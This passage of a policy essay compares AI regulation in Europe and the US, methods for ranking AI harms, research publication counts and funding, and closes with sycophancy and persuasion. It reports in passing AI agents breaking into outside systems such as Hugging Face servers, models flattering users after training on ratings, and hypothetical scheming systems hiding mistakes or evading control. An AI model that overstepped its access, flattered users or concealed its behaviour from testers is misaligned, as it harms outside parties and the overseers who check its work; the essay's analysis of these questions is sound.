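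The hiring laws in New York City and Colorado have had little effect so far.

### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI mainly by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists résumé-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. The duties for these systems were due to start on August 2, 2026.

Companies that follow official technical standards are presumed to comply with the law, but the standards bodies had published only one by October 2026. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025). In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes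 the postponement to the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gained time by delaying its rules for high-risk AI. Raposo thinks the rules demand too much, so the delay disappointed their critics as well as their supporters. For now, Europeans rejected by hiring software can rely on older discrimination and privacy law, but not on the new duties.

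The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or of children. Only 16 months earlier, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, had protested that a draft EU code made measures against such images voluntary. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. These images already harm identifiable victims, and lawmakers acted on them faster than on hiring software.

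### Four named risks

That code covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Companies that sign the final version, which the European Commission (2025) published, must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

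The AI Code of Practice lists discrimination, privacy and public mental health only as examples for companies to draw on when they look for further risks. An earlier draft had put large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list, according to Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. The next draft moved it to the optional list, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports.

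The drafters relied on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities," meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Weaker models can discriminate too, so on a narrow reading discrimination doesn't qualify. CDT objects in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act itself mentions bias and privacy among the risks of these models.

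This definition comes close to a legal test for novelty, because a harm has to arise from advanced capabilities before its reach matters. The code does recognize that a model's reach can make a risk worse, and it lists the number of users as a possible source of risk, but a familiar harm that affects a billion people can still fail the test. The high-risk duties will eventually cover discrimination in hiring, but neither set of rules clearly obliges a company to measure loneliness from everyday chatbot use.

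### America's frontier laws

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, concerns foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the dangers the act names are expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or crimes without meaningful human involvement, and models that evade control.

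Leaded gasoline would not have met this definition, because the 40 deaths and poisonings at the Bayway works fall below the threshold and no single incident caused the later loss of IQ points.

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the narrower scope a mistake. The governor had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

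SB 53 requires fairly little of companies. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the vetoed bill would have required reports within 72 hours and annual independent audits, and allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. DuPont's penalty for withholding evidence on PFAS was ten times SB 53's maximum and about 1% of the company's yearly revenue from PFOA.

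*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma." Governments may entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that can support better laws later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But SB 53 mostly produces evidence about catastrophes, so ten years of these reports could leave legislators knowing no more about hiring software than they do now.

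New York's law closely follows California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. KPMG (2026) reports that Illinois added annual independent audits for large developers. California also set standards for outside AI audits in 2026, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026).

The federal government has mostly resisted such rules and has actively opposed state regulation of advanced AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Three proposals in Congress would change this approach by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR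 Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that harm outsiders.

### Where everyday harms came first

California regulated chatbots' handling of suicide as quickly as it regulated catastrophic AI risks. SB 243 was one of more than a dozen AI laws the state enacted in 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). It requires companion chatbots to tell users that they are software when someone could reasonably be misled, and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

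From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Like OpenAI's estimates, those counts won't show whether the chatbots helped or harmed anyone.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, also started with an everyday harm. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they measure the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. A year later it turned to the break-ins. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents.

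Neither novelty nor exposure explains this record well. The laws on catastrophe are among the mildest, but they should be the strictest if fear of new dangers had driven legislators. Hiring software should also be near the top of legislators' priorities if they were responding to exposure.

The number of companies affected better explains what regulators put first. SB 53 applies to the few developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and several of them had already published safety plans. The European high-risk duties apply to firms in many industries, so they cost more and have more opponents. Laws also came quickly where victims or their families could describe what had happened, as with suicides and fake sexual images.

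Whether one set of rules can work also depends on the technology. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that systems for hiring, lending and tenant screening all make decisions about people, so the same rules on fairness and explanation can suit them all. Chatbots write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, which share no common purpose to regulate. Lawmakers who want one rule for all these uses fall back on technical traits such as computing power, which are easy to measure but poor indicators of most harms.

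Such thresholds can also favor novelty by accident. SB 1047 would have covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that the cost of training on that scale would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. New models of that scale could therefore fall outside the law as training became cheaper, even though more companies could afford to build them.

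### Old hazards and new ones

In *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983), the American lawyer and engineer Peter Huber described how regulators generally hold new hazards to a harder test than old ones, even when the new hazard is safer. The maker of a new drug or pesticide must usually show that it is safe before selling it, but once a product is in wide use, the government must usually show that it is dangerous. The American chemical law of 1976 followed the same pattern by presuming that existing chemicals were safe.

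Strict rules for new products can increase total harm. Suppose pollution from an old power plant kills ten people a year, and a new plant would kill two. A strict rule for new plants cuts the two to one, but it raises the price so much that the owner runs the old plant for five more years. Over 30 years:

- Without the rule: 30 × 2 = 60 deaths
- With the rule: (5 × 10) + (25 × 1) = 75 deaths

*Boiler Wrecks* counts the "red flag" laws for early vehicles among the regulations that did unintended harm. Britain's 1865 law required someone to walk ahead of each steam-powered road vehicle with a red flag. It did not require this for horses, although they also killed people.

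The EU's 2026 amendment has a similar effect. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A vendor with a biased résumé-screening program from 2025 can keep selling it, while a competitor who launches a fairer one in 2028 must meet every requirement. If fixing the bias would count as a significant change, the first vendor also has a reason not to fix it. The exemption may not last long, because companies revise software far more often than they rebuild power plants.

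Some extra strictness toward new products makes sense, because a new hazard may still grow and a design is easier to change before a factory or a billion users depend on it. But regulators should judge a new product by whether it is safer than what it would replace, as robotaxis seem to be on city streets.

Old hazards also become harder to regulate as people come to depend on them. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge argued that governments can easily change a young technology but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. American refiners, for example, needed more than a decade to get most of the lead out of gasoline after the EPA's 1973 order.

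Widespread use doesn't always entrench a product, though. Most American homes had spray cans when people turned against CFCs, but manufacturers had cheap substitutes. Employers could likewise replace a biased ranking program with a better one fairly easily, so the wide use of such software is a weak excuse for leaving it alone.

### Lessons from environmental health

Miranda Bogen, a technology policy researcher, proposes a different model in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026). By the 1970s, laboratories could detect chemicals at much lower levels than before, and scientists had begun to suspect that small doses caused cancer. Federal agencies used the same studies but reached very different estimates because they made different assumptions. Industry and public interest groups both sued.

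Congress turned to the National Academy of Sciences. Its 1983 report, known as the Red Book, divided risk assessment into four steps:

1. Hazard identification: can this cause harm at all?
2. Dose-response: how does the chance of harm change with the amount of exposure?
3. Exposure assessment: how many people are exposed, and how heavily?
4. Risk characterization: how much harm does this add up to, and how sure is anyone?

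A few trials have tested whether chatbots make people lonelier, with mixed results. There is even less evidence on whether the effect depends on hours of use, since the trial in which people gave up AI found no link between the size of the effect and their usual hours. Chatbot companies hold most of the data on exposure. Any total, such as the 1.9 million extra very lonely people calculated earlier, is therefore a rough guess.

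The dose-response step can change the answer even when everyone accepts the data. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million heavy users, who spend four hours a day on it, and 500 million light users, who spend 12 minutes a day. Researchers find that heavy use raises the chance of some disorder by 2 percentage points, but they can't measure the effect of light use.

| Assumption about light use | Cases among heavy users | Cases among light users | Total |
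|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rises in proportion to time | 200,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Less than an hour a day is harmless | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |

If risk is proportional to time spent using a product, most cases occur among light users, so it makes sense to change the product for everyone. A warning for heavy users is enough if use below some threshold is safe. Robert Kehoe's belief in a safe level of lead influenced lead policy in the same way for decades.

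Bogen argues that whoever chooses the assumptions largely controls the conclusion. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation adds some risk. According to Bogen, the order cited no evidence for the change.

The Red Book also separated estimating how large a harm is (risk assessment) from deciding what to do about it (risk management). Without that separation, officials can shape the numbers to suit a policy and then present the policy as science. Bogen wants the same separation for AI, but current rules mostly lack it. Under the EU code, companies measure the risks of their own models and also decide how much risk is acceptable, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. They must set their limits in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a release.

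The separation can't be complete, because choosing between the two rows in the table above is partly a decision about how cautious to be. But the separation makes that choice visible, so people can argue about it.

Bogen also wants regulators to consider harms that accumulate, such as those from a program that ranks the same people a little lower each time. Bogen warns experts not to dismiss what Peter Sandman calls outrage. Many people are angry about discriminatory hiring tools, police facial recognition and chatbots for children, and regulators who ignore them would lose the trust they need. Bogen concedes that anger with little basis can also draw money away from better-documented harms.

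The analogy has limits. The list of industrial chemicals is long but finite, while AI companies change their models constantly, and a small change can make a model much safer or more dangerous. PFAS makers also had animal studies and workers' blood tests that pointed to harm, but researchers have no comparable evidence that small amounts of chatbot use injure people.

### Ways to set priorities

A government could repeat the EPA's 1987 ranking exercise for AI. Officials would list the harms, estimate the burden of each and compare the list with current spending. Because the data are poor, sorting the harms into broad tiers would be more honest than ranking them in an exact order.

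Incident reports are a second source of information. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* recommends the system that American aviation uses. Airlines and manufacturers send reports to Mitre, a nonprofit research organization, which shares them anonymously, so companies have less reason to fear lawsuits or bad publicity. Promises to share aren't enough, since many companies joined a federal program for exchanging information on cyber threats but few contributed anything useful.

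Incident reports work best for harms that happen at a definite moment, such as the hacking of a server. A job applicant ranked just below the cutoff has no incident to report. Incident totals also mean little without a measure of use. Some robotaxi firms, for example, disclose their crashes but not their mileage.

Exposure surveys could fill part of that gap. The CDC's national blood surveys tracked the fall in lead and PFOS without anyone having to prove who had been harmed. An AI survey could ask a random sample of people how long they use chatbots and compare the answers with logs that some of them agree to share. Screening software would need a different method, because applicants don't know when a program has scored them. Vendors would have to report how many people they score and how many they recommend from each group.

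All these methods depend on people who understand the systems, and the industry hires many of them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves make public data and independent funding more important, though they don't make the advice wrong.

Better measurement can also become an excuse for delay. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, warned that more refined risk estimates could be used to justify postponing action on harms that people could already see. The doctors who cleared leaded gasoline in 1926 asked for more research, and the government never did it. A provisional rule that takes effect if the studies miss a deadline would help. Provisional rules can also be wrong, so the companies and customers who pay for them are right to ask for a review date.

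Rules about what chatbots may say can also restrict speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of the case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but American law on the question is unsettled. CSIS expects disputes over speech to break up bipartisan support for AI laws. Narrow wording reduces the problem. Europe's ban on fake sexual images, for example, covers only realistic depictions, not cartoons, and exempts images to which the person has consented. Rules on hiring software mostly avoid the speech issue, which is another reason to regulate that software early.

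### When two rankings disagree

Even with perfect data, officials would have to decide what to rank. Suppose they compare three hypothetical hazards:

| Hazard | Chance each year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion app that slightly raises suicide risk | Certain | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| An AI-assisted attack on hospitals | 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 200 |
| An AI-assisted release of an engineered virus | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |

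Ranked by burden, the app comes first and the virus last. Ranked by worst case, the order is exactly reversed.

Neither ranking shows where to spend money. Suppose $50 million could cut deaths from the app by 5%, halve the chance of the hospital attack, or cut the chance of the virus by a tenth. It would save 50 lives a year if spent on the app, 100 on the hospitals and 10 on the virus, so the hospital program comes first even though the hospital attack was second in both rankings.

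The figure for the virus is also the least reliable. If its true chance is 1 in 10,000, its burden equals the app's, and the virus program saves as many lives as the hospital program. Officials who underestimate the app can correct their mistake after a few years of data and several thousand deaths, but they may not find out that they underestimated the virus until it has killed millions.

That difference is a good reason to reserve part of the budget for worst cases instead of making them compete each year with harms that have a known toll. No risk assessment can determine how large that part should be, because it depends on how much certain harm people will accept now to reduce the chance of a much larger harm. Legislators should therefore decide it openly.

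## What safety researchers study

Legislators can weigh worst cases against everyday harms only if researchers have studied both. Critics suspect that researchers, like the public, focus more on exotic dangers than on ordinary ones. Several teams have tested this by counting papers, and their results only partly support it.

### Counting the papers

The largest count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), covers 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. It used a language model to classify each paper's main topic from its title and abstract. The "ethics" category covered harm that AI does to people, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. The "safety" category covered making highly capable systems behave as intended, understanding them, and preventing misuse and catastrophe.

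From 2020 to 2025, there were nearly twice as many ethics papers (4,226) as safety papers (2,182). But safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so safety papers mostly didn't displace them. The exception may be the machine learning and language conferences, where the ethics share fell to 4.2%.

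The often-quoted figure that only 2% of AI research is about safety is out of date, since it covers 2017 to 2022, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024).

Few of the safety papers are about catastrophic risks. Interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, accounts for 35% of them. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, accounts for 19%, and training models to behave as intended accounts for 18%. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming by AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risk.

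An earlier review found much the same. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 for AI papers with words such as "safe," "robust" and "align." They kept 383 of the 2,783 results they screened and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning errors a system makes when its data are messy. The least common was undesirable behavior, which included the few papers on human extinction. They conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary engineering safety. Their search words helped produce that result, since "robust" is a standard term for software that copes with messy data. The search also predates most of the growth that Silva measured.

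Safety researchers seldom study the people who use AI. Only 11% of the safety papers in Silva's sample contain even one sentence about harm to people, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The two groups of papers also use different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence used | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
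| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Everyday reliance on chatbots gets the least attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) ran a keyword search of about 18,000 papers from the main AI conferences of 2025. They found ten papers on mental health or thinking skills, two on addiction, and none on deskilling, which means losing a skill by letting AI do the work.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI released by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and a keyword search to find papers on eight risky areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Papers on those areas made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. No paper covered addiction or relationships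 with chatbots.

The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which aim to make models work better, so it is less bad than it sounds. Safety and reliability papers of every kind made up 16% of the companies' output.

Research therefore follows neither novelty nor exposure very closely. Researchers mostly study what they can test with a model and an automatic score. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, though they say the list rests heavily on their own perception:

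- The law already covers hate speech and illegal content, so companies work on those.
- Customers want accurate answers.
- Anyone can recognize a violent image, but a fading skill takes months to notice and doesn't show up in any single reply.
- Academics tend to follow the companies' choice of topics.

News coverage has a similar gap. *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of AI incidents from the news, lists the six most common types, which make up about three-quarters of the total. Unreliable systems come first (20%), followed by a single category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18%), then fraud (12%) and false information (11%). Neither discrimination nor dependence on chatbots is among the six.

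### What the counts miss

Conference papers are a poor measure of work on catastrophe, and the true amount is probably much larger than the 28 papers suggest. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents that accompany new models, where companies report many of their tests for dangerous abilities. METR's investigation of the July break-ins was not a conference paper either. Companies may also be withholding more of their research. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

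The counts also miss research on present harms in other fields. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a medical study in which doctors became worse at colonoscopies without AI after getting used to working with it. In a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants, those with AI help did better on data science tasks but were less able to answer technical questions about the skills they had been using. Counting only AI conference papers makes deskilling look hardly studied, although doctors and business researchers have run some of the best experiments on it.

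Sorting papers by topic also has problems. An interpretability researcher may hope to detect a scheming AI one day or may only want to fix a translation program, and it's often unclear from the abstract which. Silva's definitions also put most studies of bias in language models under ethics, which partly explains why only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race.

Silva checked this by looking at the researchers' own wording. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety. Some of the others examined harm caused by safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that wrongly penalize speakers of African American English.

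*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) supports the idea that AI safety and AI ethics research use separate vocabularies. Of 6,442 papers, 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and less than 10% matched both.

### Where the money goes

Donors focus on catastrophic risks far more than published research does. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work on AI safety, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training new people. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One grant, to a new research organization, Resolution, was $160 million, more than ten times what philanthropists worldwide used to spend on lead poisoning in a year.

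Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders expect to give in 2026, which totals about $1.85 billion, roughly three times the 2025 total. Work on AI's present effects has a much smaller fund, to which ten American foundations have pledged $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Omidyar Network, one of the ten, helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues.

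| Spending in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, capital spending | $720–740 billion |
| 13 AI safety funders | about $1.85 billion |
| Humanity AI, one year's share | $100 million |

The top row, from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), covers spending on buildings and equipment of every kind, but much of the money goes to AI data centers. The four companies spend about $2 billion a day, so in 22 hours they spend as much as the 13 safety funders give in a year.

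The figures in the lower two rows are rough. Manifund calls many of its figures best guesses and counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Its list includes the OpenAI Foundation, whose program also covers AI's effects on young people, so some of the "safety" money may go to present harms. The table also omits company spending on in-house safety teams and government and university spending on research. Universities pay for much of the work on bias, so the ratio of 18 to 1 among donors overstates the gap in total effort.

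Even well-funded organizations are short of staff. Manifund estimates that 75 people at Coefficient work on AI safety grants, and Coefficient says a lack of staff time is the main thing holding it back.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

Donors who favor catastrophic risk don't usually claim that it is the most likely harm. Many of them compare causes by three factors:

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

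- Importance is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved when resources grow by 1%.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the resources.

A $10 million gift raises funding by 10% in a field that already gets $100 million a year, and by 0.5% in a field that gets $2 billion. If the two problems are equally tractable, the better-funded one has to be 20 times as important for the gift to do as much good there.

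The argument for studying catastrophic risks relies mainly on their importance, since a catastrophe could kill everyone. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, saying that once people are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter."

Coefficient also argues that a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years, because AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within the next few years and organizations need time to hire and plan. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, was a bit skeptical of its interest in AI when he joined more than a decade ago to research global health, Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. There is some evidence that early money helped. When OpenAI needed outside help after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it turned to Redwood Research, a group that Coefficient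 had helped to start.

Tractability is the weak point, because nobody can observe whether a project has lowered the chance of extinction. The neglectedness argument for catastrophic risk is also weaker at $1 billion a year than it was when Coefficient was giving $168 million, so donors now have more reason to consider problems such as chatbot dependence. The $730 billion that technology companies spend doesn't make safety more neglected in this sense, because the formula counts only money spent on solving the problem. That spending may make the problem more urgent, however.

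### The case for studying systems in use

Strauss and colleagues think researchers can't learn how safe a product is from laboratory tests alone. A model's answers depend on how people phrase their questions and on the instructions other businesses add when they build it into their products. Those businesses may also leave out safeguards that the developer's own app has. Test designers can write questions only about failures they already know of, so the tests miss unfamiliar ones.

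Strauss and colleagues also see commerce as a source of risk. Company disclosures focus on criminals who misuse AI, but a firm that designs a chatbot to keep people talking could unintentionally do similar damage. The researchers therefore treat lawsuits over chatbots and copyright as a guide to what needs research.

Silva objects to who gets to define a catastrophe. Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that require extra safeguards when a model becomes too good at tasks such as hacking or helping to make weapons. Most set no such threshold for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions, and NVIDIA sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review. In Silva's view, whether a harm is called a "catastrophe" or a "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

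Researchers who test AI systems before release and those who study them in use each have a good argument for the kind of hazard they have in mind. Testing before release is essential when a mistake could be irreversible, and researchers found in such tests that AI agents would break into outside systems. But laboratory tests are too short to show how three years of daily use affects a teenager's friendships.

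### Who holds the records

The records that could answer such questions belong to AI companies, which can see what users ask, how the model replies and whether people come back the next day. Industry now produces more than 90% of notable AI models, and the most capable ones are the least transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In spring 2025, Strauss and colleagues found that outsiders were limited to databases of incidents from the press, a few old or heavily summarized collections of chats, and their own tests of public models.

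Post-deployment monitoring means measuring what an AI system does to people after its release. AI companies do some of it and publish selected results. Chalkidis and Søgaard summarize one such study, by OpenAI and economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that about 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work by mid-2025 and nearly 78% was for practical guidance, writing or finding information. Anthropic's Clio tool analyzes conversations while protecting users' privacy, but in 2025 it covered only people using Anthropic's own app, not the customers of businesses that build on its models.

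Figures like these show what people talk about but not what happens to them afterwards. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress have the same limitation.

Only the companies have enough users to study rare harms. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new version of ChatGPT changes the 0.15% share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning:

- With 1,000 people on each version, they expect one or two cases per group. The rate would have to more than quadruple before they could reliably notice.
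- With a million people on each version, they expect 1,500 cases per group and could detect a change of about 10%.

A company that releases an update gradually can make the larger comparison almost for free. No university can.

Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access to usage records, modeled on the rules for reporting financial trades. Approved academics would get limited samples, with random noise added to protect users' identities. Accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. In return, companies would get some protection from lawsuits, much as American banks can't be sued for reporting a suspicious transaction in good faith.

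Legal protection for sharing data would have to cover only the sharing, because protecting companies from liability for the harm as well would prevent the kind of lawsuits that revealed much of the present evidence. Privacy is a harder problem, because people tell chatbots things that can identify them even without a name. Researchers also still need to know how users fare offline, which means asking volunteers for permission to link their chats to surveys or health records.

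### Flattery, a problem for both camps

Researchers who worry about everyday harm and those who worry about catastrophe sometimes need to run the same experiments, most clearly when they study sycophancy, or flattery of users.

Chatbots can learn to flatter users because of the way companies train them. People compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. This can turn a slight bias in the raters into a fixed habit in the model. Suppose users are wrong in 200 conversations, and raters prefer the flattering answer to the honest one 55% of the time in those cases. A model that imitated the raters would flatter in 110 of the 200. But training rewards the model for choosing whichever answer raters are more likely to prefer, so with enough training it flatters in all 200.

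Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI explained that it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

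A full study of the problem would have three parts:

1. Before release, researchers ask the model to judge the same essay twice. One request says the user wrote it and the other says a stranger did. They count how often the verdict changes. This needs no private data.
2. After release, the company samples real conversations to find out how often users bring a mistaken belief and how often the model corrects it.
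3. Researchers randomly give volunteers a more or less flattering version and follow them for months.

The last two parts show how much harm flattery does now, and three-week results from Ibrahim and colleagues already suggest that it makes real social life less satisfying. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a survey of almost 600 users of AI friendship apps in which people who found their AI friend more agreeable also showed more signs of addiction, though the survey can't show which came first. Companies have little reason to run these studies themselves, because users like flattery and a company that removes it may lose customers.

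Researchers who worry about catastrophe see flattery as evidence that training can go wrong. The developers wanted a helpful model and got one that pleases whoever scores it. A more capable system with the same habit might hide its mistakes from the people who check its work. Researchers can also use flattery to test whether a correction extends to new cases. If they train a model to stop praising bad essays and it still praises bad business plans, the correction was too narrow, and they should not trust the same method to remove a more dangerous habit. Success would be weaker evidence that the method works on dangerous habits, because a flattering chatbot isn't trying to conceal its flattery from testers, as a scheming system would.

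Persuasion is another shared problem. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, says that leading models will often help persuade people toward harmful ends today, and that the danger will grow as people rely on more capable systems for decisions. According to Founders Pledge, Google is the only major lab whose published safety framework tracks persuasion as a formal capability. However, the EU's code requires the companies that sign it to assess harmful manipulation.

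Most problems don't overlap this closely. An audit of résumé software reveals little about whether an AI agent would escape its operators, and a test of whether a model can help build a virus reveals nothing about who gets a job interview. Shared projects are worth funding, but they can't replace research on hiring software or engineered viruses.
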